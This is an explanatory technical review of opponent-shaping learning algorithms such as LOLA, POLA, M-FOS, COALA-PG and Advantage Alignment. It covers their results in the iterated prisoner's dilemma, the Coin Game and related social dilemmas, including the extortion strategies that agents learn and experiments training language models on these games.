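In the version of the prisoner's dilemma that Foerster and colleagues use, the players get −1 each for mutual cooperation, −2 each for mutual defection, and 0 and −3 when one defects alone. Cooperating therefore always costs a player 1 point and gives the co-player 2. Suppose that the agent cooperates with probability a after the co-player has cooperated and with probability d after it has defected, while the co-player cooperates with probability q whatever happens. In a long game the agent cooperates in a share A = qa + (1 − q)d of all rounds, and the average payoffs are

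V₁ = −2 − A + 2q and V₂ = −2 − q + 2A.

Suppose all three probabilities start at 0.5. A naive agent's slopes are −q for a and −(1 − q) for d. Both start at −0.5, so the agent learns to cooperate less in either situation. The co-player's slope is −1 + 2(a − d), which starts at −1, so it also learns to defect.

Each unit of q is initially worth 2 points to a LOLA agent. Raising a by one unit raises the co-player's slope by 2, and raising d by one unit lowers it by 2. The extra term is therefore 4η for a and −4η for d. With η = 0.5, the agent's slopes become −0.5 + 2 = 1.5 for a and −0.5 − 2 = −2.5 for d, so it learns to return cooperation and punish defection. Once a exceeds d by more than 0.5, the co-player's own slope turns positive, so it learns to cooperate more out of self-interest.

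Predicting the co-player's next step would not be enough. An agent that treated the predicted step as fixed would have the same two negative slopes, with the predicted q in place of the current one. LookAhead, an older method that works this way, ends in unconditional defection, as Zhao, Grosse and colleagues note in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022).

### The original experiments

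Foerster and colleagues first gave each agent five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. This game is small enough to calculate every slope exactly. Over 50 training runs, LOLA agents averaged −1.06 per round when paired with each other, close to the −1 of full cooperation, while naive learners averaged −1.98. They classed 81% of the LOLA policies as tit-for-tat. The payoffs are better evidence than this classification, because 21% of the naive policies were also classed as tit-for-tat even though the naive learners' payoffs show almost no cooperation.

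Mixed pairings show who gains from switching methods. Second-order LOLA in the last row assumes that its co-player uses LOLA.

| First player, second player | First player's payoff | Second player's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Naive, naive | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA, naive | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA, LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |
| LOLA, second-order LOLA | −1.14 | −1.17 |

A naive learner gains by switching to LOLA whether or not its co-player is naive, and it also gains when only its co-player switches. Switching from LOLA to the second-order version lowers the payoff from −1.04 to −1.17, so there was no sign of an arms race. LOLA also earned the highest average score in a tournament against older learning algorithms. But all these rivals are fairly simple learners, and Foerster and colleagues leave open whether an adversary that searched more widely could exploit LOLA.

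They then tested LOLA on the Coin Game, which Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich had designed as a harder relative of the iterated prisoner's dilemma. A red agent and a blue agent move around a small grid, picking up red and blue coins. Any coin earns the agent that picks it up 1 point, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. Two greedy agents average zero, because each coin earns one of them 1 point and, half the time, the other loses 2. If they leave each other's coins alone, both score above zero. Naive learners picked up coins regardless of colour, while about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour.

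### Noisy slopes and hidden parameters

In the Coin Game, nobody can calculate the slopes exactly, so the agents must estimate them from sampled games. The extra term is harder to estimate than an ordinary slope because it contains a second derivative, the change in one slope as another player's parameters change. Foerster and colleagues derived an estimate that is correct on average but noisy. When they used estimates instead of exact slopes in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the average payoff fell from −1.06 to −1.17. Later methods mostly use DiCE, an estimator that lets standard machine-learning software compute higher derivatives from sampled play.

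The LOLA rule also contains the co-player's parameters, which a rival would be unlikely to reveal. The agent can instead fit a model of the co-player's policy to the moves it observes. With fitted models, the share of own-colour coins fell from about 80% to about 60%. Many different settings of a neural network's weights produce the same behaviour, so a model can predict every move correctly and still have the wrong slopes. Even with a good model, the agent has to know the co-player's payoffs and assume its learning rate.

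### Two agents that both expect the other to yield

LOLA can also make matters worse, as *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) shows with the Tandem game. One player picks a number x to minimise the loss (x + y)² − 2x, and the other picks y to minimise (x + y)² − 2y. Each would like to raise its own number, but a large sum hurts both. Naive learners settle where x + y = 1, with a combined loss of 0. A LOLA agent pushes its number higher because it expects a naive co-player to back down. If both use LOLA, neither backs down. With η = 0.1, the rule derived above settles at x + y = 1.25, where the combined loss is 0.625.

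Alistair Letcher and colleagues proposed the first fix, Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), in 2019. It interpolates between LOLA and LookAhead (Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues, *LOQA*, 2024). LookAhead agents have no incentive to leave the line x + y = 1, and SOS has been proved to converge to stable points like those on the line, though the proof doesn't cover every setting. Willi and colleagues show that SOS, like LOLA, diverges in another simple game if the assumed learning rate is above 1.

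The Tandem result seemed to arise because each LOLA agent assumes that its co-player is naive, which is false when two LOLA agents play each other. One could instead let the agent assume a LOLA co-player, then a co-player that assumes a LOLA co-player, and so on. Willi and colleagues measured the mismatch between the steps that the players assume and the steps they take. At a learning rate of 0.1, six levels of this reasoning cut the mismatch in the Tandem game from 0.08 to 0.000002. At a rate of 1, the mismatch grew from 128 to 131,072.

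Their own method, COLA, avoids the regress. It trains two neural networks that output the players' updates, and adjusts them until each update is the right LOLA-style response to the other. In the Tandem game, this removed almost all of the mismatch at every rate they tried. They also tested a small bargaining game in which one player offers to split $10 either 5–5 or 8–2, and the other can reject the unfair offer, leaving both with nothing. At high assumed learning rates, COLA was the only method that reliably reached the fair split. At low rates, every method ended with the unfair split in this game and defected in the iterated prisoner's dilemma.

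Consistent assumptions did not stop the pushing, though. Willi and colleagues prove that even perfectly consistent updates can move agents away from the stable points of the Tandem game, and COLA did so in their experiments. The problem seems to be shaping itself, because each agent tries to influence the other and keeps trying even when it correctly expects resistance.

### One policy, two different updates

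Whether a LOLA agent learns to cooperate can depend on how its policy is parameterized. Zhao and colleagues gave a single LOLA update to each of two neural networks with different weights but identical behaviour, and the resulting policies differed widely. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma with one round of memory, LOLA always found tit-for-tat when the policy was a plain table of probabilities. It failed with neural networks when the benefit of cooperation was small, and it failed completely when Zhao and colleagues kept the table but mixed its entries using a reversible formula. Their standard for tit-for-tat was lenient, requiring agents only to earn over 80% of the best joint reward and to cooperate with less than 65% probability after a defection.

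Their repair, proximal LOLA or POLA, measures the size of an update by the change in behaviour. The agent looks for the new policy that maximises

V₁ − β × D,

where V₁ is its return after the co-player's update, D is the distance between its old and new move probabilities, and β sets how much that distance counts. It supposes that the co-player updates in the same way. Everything in this formula depends on behaviour alone, so two networks that behave alike end up with the same new policy, provided that the best solution is unique. It also no longer matters if a fitted model of the co-player has the wrong weights, as long as it predicts the right moves.

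The formula usually can't be solved exactly, so Zhao and colleagues approximate the solution with many small steps. The approximation still worked much better than LOLA for agents that remember the whole game. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, POLA agents almost always cooperated with each other and defected against a constant defector, while LOLA agents often learned to defect against everyone. In the Coin Game, POLA agents scored close to the cooperative maximum. The LOLA agents in this comparison did worse, though Zhao and colleagues caution that the original Coin Game results are not directly comparable with theirs.

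### Lower cost

POLA needs many simulated games for each update. Aghajohari and colleagues removed the co-player's learning step from the calculation. Their method, LOQA, assumes that the co-player prefers actions with higher long-run value, choosing an action of value Q with probability proportional to e^Q. Suppose the co-player values cooperation at 1 and defection at 2. It then cooperates with probability e/(e + e²), or 27%. If the agent retaliates often enough to lower the value of defection to 0.5, the probability rises to 62%. The agent can estimate its influence on these values from ordinary sampled games, so it does not have to compute the co-player's successive updates.

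LOQA took 2 hours to train agents for the Coin Game, and POLA took 8 on the same type of graphics processor. LOQA agents averaged 0.3 points per step with each other, compared with 0.35 for unconditional cooperators. Against a constant defector, LOQA agents lost only 0.05 points per step and POLA agents lost 0.03. Both methods seem to pass the tests of collective welfare and resistance to exploitation in this game, at least against a defector that does not adapt.

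The result for the iterated prisoner's dilemma has proved harder to repeat. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) obtained LOQA's published policy in one of three runs with the paper's settings and in none of three with the settings in its released code. They also had trouble reproducing Advantage Alignment, a later opponent-shaping method that also uses estimates of the co-player's values. They did reproduce LOLA's original scores.

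### More than two players

An agent with one co-player can respond to every defection directly, but in a group, punishing a defector usually hurts the cooperators too, and each co-player also learns from all the others. *Leading the Pack* (Souly, Willi and colleagues, 2023) tested shaping with three to five players in four repeated games. Besides LOLA, it used SHAPER, a model-free method that learns from experience how its behaviour over many games changes what its co-players learn.

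In most games, collective welfare was higher when a single SHAPER agent joined a group of naive learners than when all the players were naive learners. The agent often achieved this by exploiting the others, which it did in every three-player game. The advantage shrank as the groups grew, and in the largest groups neither method did better than naive learning.

How easily learners find cooperation depends on the share of players who must contribute, as well as the number of players. In a version of the tragedy of the commons, everyone gets a benefit of 5 if enough players each contribute 3. Both the four-player and the five-player game required three contributors. If everyone chooses at random, three or more contribute 31% of the time in the group of four and 50% of the time in the group of five, so learners can find cooperation by chance more easily in the larger group.

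Several shapers in one group could lower collective welfare. In the prisoner's dilemma for several players, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives 2 to every other player. Welfare was highest when about a third of the players were shapers. When shapers formed a majority, they exploited the naive learners so heavily that the group earned less overall. In the snowdrift game, where one player clearing the road is enough for everybody, additional shapers raised welfare because they could agree on which naive learner would clear it. They did not improve welfare in the tragedy of the commons or the stag hunt, which both need many cooperators. Two shapers among three players did coordinate, with one cooperating and the other defecting, but this coordination failed in larger groups.

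The training setup favored coordination, because each group of shapers trained together and never played against shapers from other groups. Coordination would probably be even harder among shapers that had not trained together.

### Learning the learning rule

Researchers designed LOLA and most of its successors by hand. Lee and colleagues instead trained a neural network as the learning rule. Their system, DUOS, plays a 20-round match and then summarises what happened after each possible outcome of the previous round, including how often the co-player cooperated and how much DUOS earned. From this summary and DUOS's own payoffs, the network computes how to change each probability of cooperating. Unlike the LOLA family, DUOS needs no information about the co-player's parameters, payoffs or learning rule once training is over.

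To train the network, Lee and colleagues had it guide agents, each starting from a random policy, through series of 100 matches. The co-players were naive learners, copies of DUOS, and agents that almost always cooperated or almost always defected. The researchers added random noise to the network's decisions and reinforced the decisions that led to higher rewards later in the series. They then trained opponents specifically to beat DUOS and added them to the co-players as its training continued. The procedure does not explicitly reward shaping or reciprocity.

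The table shows the average payoff per round over 50 matches of the iterated prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The LOLA and POLA versions fit a model to the co-player's moves.

| Co-player | DUOS | Co-player's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 2.93 | 2.93 |
| Naive learner | 3.96 | 0.90 |
| LOLA | 2.58 | 2.76 |
| SHAPER | 1.93 | 2.13 |
| POLA variant | 1.28 | 1.48 |

By the last match, the naive learner cooperated in 93% of rounds. Lee and colleagues checked whether this was due to shaping by replaying the matches with DUOS's final policy from the start. The naive learner then cooperated in only 14% of rounds by the end, so the changes in DUOS's policy over the original matches had led it to cooperate. The result was worse for the naive learner than extortion, in which the co-player still does best by cooperating. The naive learner averaged 0.90, but could have secured at least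 1 by always defecting.

DUOS cooperated well with copies of itself, including copies from separate training runs, a real but limited success with unfamiliar partners. It did much worse with other shaping methods. LOLA and the POLA variant did no better when paired with each other, averaging 1.34 and 1.39. The averages include early matches, when the agents were still learning, but many are closer to mutual defection than to mutual cooperation. DUOS won the tournament with a mean of 2.18, ahead of LOLA's 1.96, although it earned less than its co-player in six of eight pairings.

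The Coin Game has too many situations to adjust one by one, so Lee and colleagues had to simplify the rule. In the simplified version, the network could only scale an ordinary policy-gradient step up or down, and it learned to leave the step almost unchanged. The automatic search therefore found no shaping in the larger game, possibly because the simplified rule could not produce it.

In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other. Each gets 3 points if both swerve and 0 if both go straight. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. DUOS played using the rule it had learned in the prisoner's dilemma. Against SHAPER, which had trained only with naive learners that eventually gave way, DUOS averaged 0.07 points per round and SHAPER averaged 0.27, because neither would swerve.

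## Google's mixed-population training: from mutual extortion to cooperation

SHAPER and DUOS did badly together in the game of chicken because neither gave way. Extortion is the equivalent of refusing to give way in the prisoner's dilemma. An extorter makes cooperation its co-player's best response while keeping the larger share of the gains. Two extorters with fixed strategies also do badly together, but a team at Google has found that two extorters that are still learning can push each other into cooperating, provided that they also train with other kinds of partner.

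### Extortion

*Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) shows that one player of the iterated prisoner's dilemma can fix the relation between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the other player does. In an example with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the extorter looks only at the last round and takes its probability of cooperating from the table. A gain here is a payoff minus 1, the payoff for mutual defection.

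| Last round | Extorter's gain | Co-player's gain | Extorter's gain minus 3 × co-player's gain | Extorter's probability of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | 11/13 |
| Only the extorter cooperated | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1/2 |
| Only the co-player cooperated | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Press and Dyson prove the relation with determinants, but a shorter argument also works. After a round in which the extorter cooperated, its probability of cooperating falls from 1 to 22/26 or 13/26, a change of −4/26 or −13/26. After a round in which it defected, the probability rises from 0 to 7/26 or stays at 0. These changes are the numbers in the fourth column divided by 26. They must average zero over a long game, because the extorter's rate of cooperation cannot keep rising or falling. The fourth column must therefore average zero too, so the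 extorter's average gain is three times the co-player's.

The co-player can therefore raise its own payoff only by raising the extorter's three times as much, and it does best by always cooperating. The extorter then cooperates in 7 out of every 11 rounds and averages about 3.73, while the co-player averages 1.91. If the co-player always defects, both end up with 1. The extorter can also use other factors, and tit-for-tat is a special case with a factor of 1. As the factor grows, the extorter's best average approaches 4.33 and the co-player's approaches 1, so the co-player's incentive to cooperate disappears.

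A naive learner has no defence against extortion. In all of Press and Dyson's simulations, a co-player that only adjusted its strategy to raise its own payoff ended up cooperating fully, although they did not prove that this always happens. A co-player that understands the strategy can refuse to cooperate, giving up as much as 0.91 points per round, but this helps only if the extorter responds by demanding less. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports that people also gave in when they played against computer programs in the laboratory. More than half of the extortionate programs eventually averaged more than the payoff for mutual cooperation. Extortion scored higher than a more generous strategy when the games were long enough and the subjects knew that they were playing against a computer.

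When two players both use the strategy in the table, each player's gain must be three times the other's. That is possible only if both gains are zero, so the pair ends in mutual defection. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* points out that extortionate strategies also fail to take over evolving populations.

### Treating the co-player's learning as a game

LOLA looks one learning step ahead and needs a formula for that step. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) instead treats the co-player's entire learning process as a meta-game, in which each turn is a complete iterated prisoner's dilemma. At each turn, the agent, M-FOS, observes both players' latest policies and chooses its next one. The co-player then updates its policy by its own rule. M-FOS is trained to maximise its total return over 100 turns, so it can accept a low return in one turn if the co-player's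 learning makes up for it later. It needs no formula for how the co-player learns, because it observes the effects during training.

Lu and colleagues used the payoffs from the LOLA experiments, in which each player gets −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Against a naive learner, M-FOS averaged −0.51 and the learner −2.14, less than the learner could have guaranteed itself by always defecting. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner had become cooperative, then alternated between an extortionate policy and plain defection. The learner always responded too late because it changed its policy one small step at a time.

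To remove this delay, the researchers built a co-player that saw M-FOS's next policy in advance and took a thousand learning steps to find the best response to it. M-FOS still averaged −0.71, and the two players' payoffs lay almost on the straight line that defines extortion. Nothing in the algorithm refers to extortion, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) says that M-FOS spontaneously rediscovered the strategy.

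Lu and colleagues also report that M-FOS exploited LOLA, scoring −0.73 while LOLA scored −2.09. They got this result when they trained M-FOS with a genetic algorithm. When they used a policy-gradient method instead, M-FOS and LOLA cooperated almost fully, scoring −1.03 and −1.02. Their main results give the better of the two methods' scores for each pairing.

Copies of M-FOS averaged −1.01 with each other and mostly played tit-for-tat. During training, every partner was at first a naive learner, and the share of naive learners then fell gradually until only copies remained. Lu and colleagues introduced this schedule because agents that learn independently from the start are unstable and depend heavily on their starting values. They did not explain why beginning with naive learners should lead to cooperation.

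### From matrix games to grid worlds

M-FOS uses one network to play and another to plan across games. In *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024) combined both roles in SHAPER, a single recurrent network whose memory carries over from step to step and from game to game within a series. The memory can therefore hold both the co-player's recent moves and how its behaviour has changed since earlier games.

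The main test was a grid-world version of the prisoner's dilemma. Agents pick up "cooperate" and "defect" coins, then hit each other with a beam to play a round. An agent holding one cooperate coin and three defect coins cooperates with 25% probability. Two naive learners earned 5.6 points each per episode. When SHAPER played with a naive learner, SHAPER earned 22.4 and the learner 21.5. SHAPER achieved this by picking up nearly all the coins early, especially the defect coins, which left the learner with little except cooperate coins. This strategy depends on this game's rules. In the ordinary iterated prisoner's dilemma, where neither player can take away the other's option to defect, SHAPER averaged −0.1 and the naive learner −2.8.

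Khan and colleagues also paired agents that had trained only with naive learners in the grid world. Two SHAPER agents earned 16.5 points each, but when SHAPER played M-FOS, they earned only 7.3 and 5.1 points. As with DUOS, SHAPER's success with copies of itself did not extend to every other shaping method.

The same experiments cast doubt on the Coin Game as a test of reciprocity. An agent with no memory did about as well there as SHAPER, because the positions of the players and coins often reveal who has just defected. An agent can also take every coin before a new co-player reaches it, which stops the co-player from learning.

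### Why two extorters can end up cooperating

Meulemans and colleagues explain why training partners matter. They used a prisoner's dilemma that pays each player 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. If only one player defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. In a version small enough to calculate every gradient exactly, they trained learning-aware agents, which, like M-FOS, take their co-players' learning into account. These agents learned to extort when their partners were naive learners, even if they began by always defecting. When two of these extorters then trained with each other, both became cooperative.

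An extortion strategy rewards cooperation from any opponent, including another extorter. Two players who both use Press and Dyson's example strategy, shown in the table, are stuck in mutual defection at 1 point each. If one of them begins to cooperate after 1% of the rounds in which both defected, its average score rises by about 0.03 and the other player's by about 0.09. Each player therefore has a selfish reason to cooperate, even though the other gains three times as much, so learning moves both of them away from defection.

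But agents must first learn to extort, and for that they need partners that visibly respond to them. In mixed groups, the learning-aware agents moved from defection towards extortion by playing naive learners, and then towards cooperation by playing each other. Groups of only learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection. These agents update their policies only after a long series of games, so none sees another learn during the series. An agent that always defects therefore gets no sign that reciprocity would change anyone's behaviour.

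This account also explains LOLA's success, because a LOLA agent models its co-player as a naive learner that starts from the co-player's actual policy. If the agent looks only a few steps ahead, the modeled co-player still resembles the real one, so the agent is subject to both pressures. When Meulemans and colleagues made LOLA agents look 20 steps ahead, the agents tried to extort each other and received little reward.

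In larger games the agents have to estimate the slopes from sampled play. A naive learner updates after a batch of games played in parallel, so one action by its partner has only a small effect on the update, but the update changes the learner's behaviour in every later game. The team's learning rule, COALA-PG, credits each action with the remaining reward in its own game plus the later rewards in all the parallel games. With a batch of 100, an action can be credited with rewards from 100 later games at once. By comparison, the M-FOS rule gives the current game too much weight.

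Meulemans and colleagues tested both rules with the same recurrent network in a mixed group. Agents trained with COALA-PG cooperated with one another and extorted naive learners, while under the M-FOS rule the whole group ended up defecting. In a simplified two-player Cleanup game, COALA-PG agents earned more with each other than agents trained by the older rules, shared the cleaning more evenly and fired at each other less. They got naive partners to do more of the cleaning, but those partners still earned more than naive partners of agents trained by the older rules. Each of these tests used only five training runs.

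### Learning within a single game

Both M-FOS and COALA-PG require the designer to supply fast naive learners for slower agents to shape. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) propose that a single kind of agent can play both roles. Their agents are sequence models, networks that read the whole game so far before choosing each move. They can adapt to a co-player during a game without changing their weights, which is called in-context learning. This fast adaptation should make them as easy to extort as naive learners. Training changes their weights slowly, over many games, so they can also learn to extort other agents by exploiting that fast adaptation.

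An agent will learn this ability only if it needs it. Weis and colleagues therefore had each learning agent play half its games against another learning agent and half against a randomly drawn fixed strategy. Each fixed strategy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round, and these can take any value from 0 to 1. Games lasted 100 rounds, with the same payoffs as in the earlier study. The agents weren't told which kind of co-player they faced, so they had to infer it from the co-player's moves.

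Defecting against the random fixed strategies usually earns a higher payoff than cooperating, because their average reciprocity is zero. Playing against them therefore doesn't teach the learning agents to cooperate, so any cooperation between those agents has to come from the way they affect each other.

The researchers tried two learning algorithms. The first, advantage actor-critic (A2C), is a standard policy-gradient method. The agent learns both a policy and an estimate of how much reward it can still expect at each point in the game, and it compares the result of each move with that estimate. It is otherwise a naive learner.

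Weis and colleagues designed the second algorithm, predictive policy improvement (PPI), themselves. The network first learns to predict everything in the game: its own moves, the co-player's moves and the rewards. Before each move, the agent uses these predictions to simulate the next 15 rounds several times, and so estimates a value Q for cooperating and for defecting. It then chooses each action with a probability proportional to

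p × exp(βQ),

where p is the probability that the network predicted for the action and β is 0.01. If both actions start at 50% and defecting is worth 10 points more over the simulated rounds, the probability of defecting rises to about 52.5%. The new games become training data, the network learns to predict the slightly improved behaviour, and the cycle starts again. PPI agents went through 30 such cycles of 20,000 games each, after initial training on 200,000 games between random fixed strategies.

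With both algorithms, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other in the mixed pool. The results are averages over 10 training runs. Partway through training, agents of both types tried to extort each other at the start of a game, then cooperated more as it went on. They mostly defected against fixed strategies that did not behave like tit-for-tat.

### Taking the pool apart

Weis and colleagues then removed one ingredient at a time. When learning agents played only against each other, without fixed strategies, they ended in mutual defection. For PPI, the initial training games also had to change from fixed strategies to purely random moves, so either change could explain the defection. But A2C, which has no initial training, also ended in defection, so the loss of varied partners seems to be the cause.

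In the other experiment the pool stayed the same, but each agent was told at the start of a game whether its co-player was another learner or a fixed strategy, and if it was a fixed strategy, the agent also received its exact probabilities. These agents also ended in mutual defection. Weis and colleagues conclude that an agent which already knows its co-player has no need to adapt during the game, so other agents cannot extort it, and without that extortion the agents do not learn to cooperate.

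Another possible explanation comes from *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (2026), which reports that identity information also hindered cooperation among learners that could choose their partners. The paper argues that an agent can profit quickly by learning to defect against one known individual, whereas a cooperative agent must learn to deal safely with several others. If something similar happened in the mixed pool, labels could cause defection without extortion. Directly measuring how easily others could extort the labelled agents would help separate the two explanations, but Weis and colleagues do not report such a measurement.

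They tested the proposed mechanism more directly by building it in three stages. First, they trained a PPI agent only against random fixed strategies. In test games, it quickly found the best response to each of several strategies. They then froze this agent's weights and trained a new agent solely against it, which learned to extort it by exploiting its tendency to adapt. Finally, they trained two of these extorters against each other. Cooperation increased both within single games and from one round of training to the next.

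The extortion in the second stage was modest. The PPI extorter averaged about 0.9 points per round, more than its victim got but slightly less than the 1 point that mutual cooperation would have given it. An A2C agent in the same position averaged about 1.25. It played irregularly, and Weis and colleagues suspect that it had found a complicated way to exploit its particular victim.

The last stage produced less consistent results with A2C. Pairs of A2C extorters first moved towards cooperation, but some later returned to defection, depending on the random seed. Weis and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. A2C agents did cooperate in the full mixed pool, perhaps because the fixed strategies there keep forcing them to adapt. The three-stage test supports the account well for PPI but only partly for A2C.

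### How far the result reaches

The method requires agents that others can exploit, at least during training, which is in tension with making them robust against exploitation. The finished agents might no longer have this weakness, since agents partway through training already defected against fixed strategies that did not reciprocate. But a fixed strategy doesn't adapt to exploit an opponent's weaknesses. Weis and colleagues trained a new agent to exploit the first-stage agent, and they don't report doing the same with the finished cooperators. Companies that deploy agents would also have good reason to make them hard to exploit, and doing so before the agents had learned to cooperate might remove the pressure that produces cooperation.

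The evidence also comes from a single game with two players and two actions. The team tried only one mixture of partners, with half the games against uniformly random strategies, so it is unclear how much variety the method needs or which kind. Shaping has often worked less well in groups. In a donation game for ten agents, where a player can give up some reward to give another player a larger one, *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) found that agents trained with LOLA or another shaping method did worse than agents that judged one another by experience and gossip. That comparison did not include the mixed pool. No independent replication of the mixed-pool result seems to have appeared.

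The fixed length of the games could matter more for capable agents. If agents know which round is last, they can defect in it without being punished later, which weakens the threat of punishment in earlier rounds. Weis and colleagues argue that 100 rounds are long enough for their small networks to behave as if the game had no end, but a more capable model that kept count might not behave this way.

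Weis and colleagues suggest that their approach could extend to large language models, which already learn in context and train on very varied material, but they did not test this. Their agents had a memory of only 128 numbers and had learned only the game. Other groups have trained language models on social dilemmas by different methods, including ShapeLLM and using past agents as partners.

Existing language models cooperate at different rates despite their varied training material. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models in 38 games. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, and the best predictor of a model's rate was which company developed it. Over four generations, the rate fell from 50.3% to 1.5% for OpenAI's models and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% for Google's. The newest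 Google models cooperated throughout repeated games but always defected once their co-player could no longer punish them. These results don't refute the mixed-pool account, because Affonso tested finished models rather than training them against one another. A direct test would train language models in a pool of learning and fixed partners and compare them with models trained only among themselves.

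## Advantage Alignment: language models trained on social dilemmas

Unlike the agents in Google's mixed pool, language models start with habits such as sharing and keeping promises, which they learn from human writing and from their training as assistants. These habits might protect them from the drift into defection. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* by training language models on three social dilemmas. Ordinary reinforcement learning made all of them greedy. The team then adapted Advantage Alignment, an opponent-shaping method that needs little enough compute to be practical for networks with billions of parameters.

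### Repaying the co-player

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues developed the method for small networks in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024). An advantage measures how much the players' moves raise or lower a player's expected points. Suppose an agent expects 20 points from the rest of a game. If the next moves raise this to 23, including the points from the current round, their advantage for the agent is +3. Ordinary policy-gradient learning makes an agent's move more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

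Like LOQA, Advantage Alignment assumes that the co-player tends to choose actions with a high long-run value, and the agent can influence that value. If the co-player makes a generous move in round 4, the agent can raise the value of such moves by treating the co-player well in later rounds, or lower the value of a hostile move by treating the co-player badly afterwards.

Duque and colleagues turn this idea into a learning rule by working out how the agent's later moves change the value of the co-player's earlier ones. To keep the formula simple, they drop the part of the calculation that makes the co-player's action probabilities add up to one. In round t, the agent learns from the following quantity instead of its ordinary advantage:

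A₁(t) + βγ × H(t) × A₂(t), where H(t) = Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A₁(k).

A₁(t) and A₂(t) are the advantages of the agent and the co-player in round t, γ is the discount factor, and β sets the strength of the added term. The sum H(t) runs over all earlier rounds k and measures how well the agent has fared, with the latest rounds counting the most.

Let β be 1 and γ be 0.9. If the agent's advantage was 2 in the last round and 1 in the round before, then H is 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 1 = 2.61. If the two advantages were −2 and −1, H is −2.61. Now suppose the agent can make a generous move, with an advantage of −1 for itself and +2 for the co-player, or a selfish move with the opposite advantages.

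| Move | Ordinary learning | After a good recent history | After a bad recent history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | −1 | 3.7 | −5.7 |
| Selfish | 1 | −3.7 | 5.7 |

Ordinary learning favours the selfish move regardless of what happened before. Advantage Alignment favours the generous move if the agent has fared well and the selfish move if it has fared badly, as in tit-for-tat. Small networks trained this way learned a policy close to tit-for-tat in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, with similar results across ten training runs. Lee and colleagues later had trouble reproducing the method.

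LOLA is impractical for a language model because the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of parameters. Advantage Alignment needs only the gradients used in ordinary policy-gradient learning. Duque and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, LOLA's extra term also multiplies the two players' advantages. They also prove that the term Advantage Alignment adds is zero at a Nash equilibrium. Agents will therefore stay in either a cooperative equilibrium or mutual defection once they reach it, so the method has to steer them away from defection before they settle into it.

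### The three games

Piche and colleagues use three games, each with two players and ten rounds. One is the iterated prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs. Language models' training data probably includes a lot about this game, so the instructions leave out its name and label the two moves A and B.

The second game, Split No-Comm, is a text version of an older item-splitting game. In each round, two players divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls. Each item is worth either 1 or 10 to a player, and both players can see all the values. The players always value at least one type of item differently, but the whole collection is worth the same to both. Each player proposes how many items of each type to keep. If the proposals for a type add up to more than ten, the game divides those items in proportion to the proposals. Neither player can reject a deal, so negotiations cannot fail.

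When two greedy players each ask for all ten of every item, each gets half. Suppose hats are worth 10 to the first player and 1 to the second, books are the reverse, and balls are worth 10 to both. Greedy players then get 50 + 5 + 50 = 105 points each. If each player instead takes all of the item it values more and they split the balls evenly, each gets 100 + 50 = 150. If balls are worth only 1 to both, greedy players get 60 each and cooperative players get 105. Averaged over the two cases, greedy players get 82.5 points each per round and cooperative players get 127.5.

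The team designed the third game, Trust-and-Split, so that the players would have to talk. The players divide ten coins. Each receives a different hand from rock, paper and scissors, and neither can see the other's. Coins are worth 10 each to the player with the winning hand and 1 each to the other. Each player sends one message and then proposes how many coins to keep. The game reveals the hands and proposals before the next round, so a player can find out about a lie and respond to it. A player that asks for p coins while the other asks for p′ receives

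10 × p / max(10, p + p′).

If both cooperate, the player with the winning hand asks for ten coins and the other asks for none. The first scores 100 points and the second 0, and since each holds the winning hand half the time, each averages 50. If both are greedy, each asks for ten and receives 10 × 10/20 = 5 coins. These are worth 50 points to the player with the winning hand and 5 to the other, so each averages 27.5.

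A player with the losing hand gains 5 points by being greedy, while the other player loses 50. Giving up the coins is therefore a small sacrifice, and even a weak tendency to return favours would make it worthwhile. This makes Trust-and-Split a milder dilemma than the prisoner's dilemma, where a player who defects against a cooperator gains 2 points and the other player loses 3.

### Ordinary training makes language models greedy

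Piche and colleagues based their training on GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a policy-gradient method for language models. In its usual form, the model answers the same prompt several times, and the advantage of each answer is its reward minus the average reward. Answering each prompt several times takes too much compute in a long game, because each prompt contains all the earlier rounds and the number of different prompts grows quickly.

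The team therefore compares whole games, played in groups that share a random seed so that the hands or item values are the same in every game of a group. Without the shared seed, an agent that happened to get many winning hands would seem to have played well. An agent's advantage in a given round is its return from that round onwards, minus the average return from the same point in the other games of the group. If four games have returns of 60, 40, 30 and 30 from round 3 onwards, the agent's advantage in round 3 of the first game is 60 − 33.3 = 26.7. The team calls the method multi-agent GRPO when each agent learns only from its own advantages.

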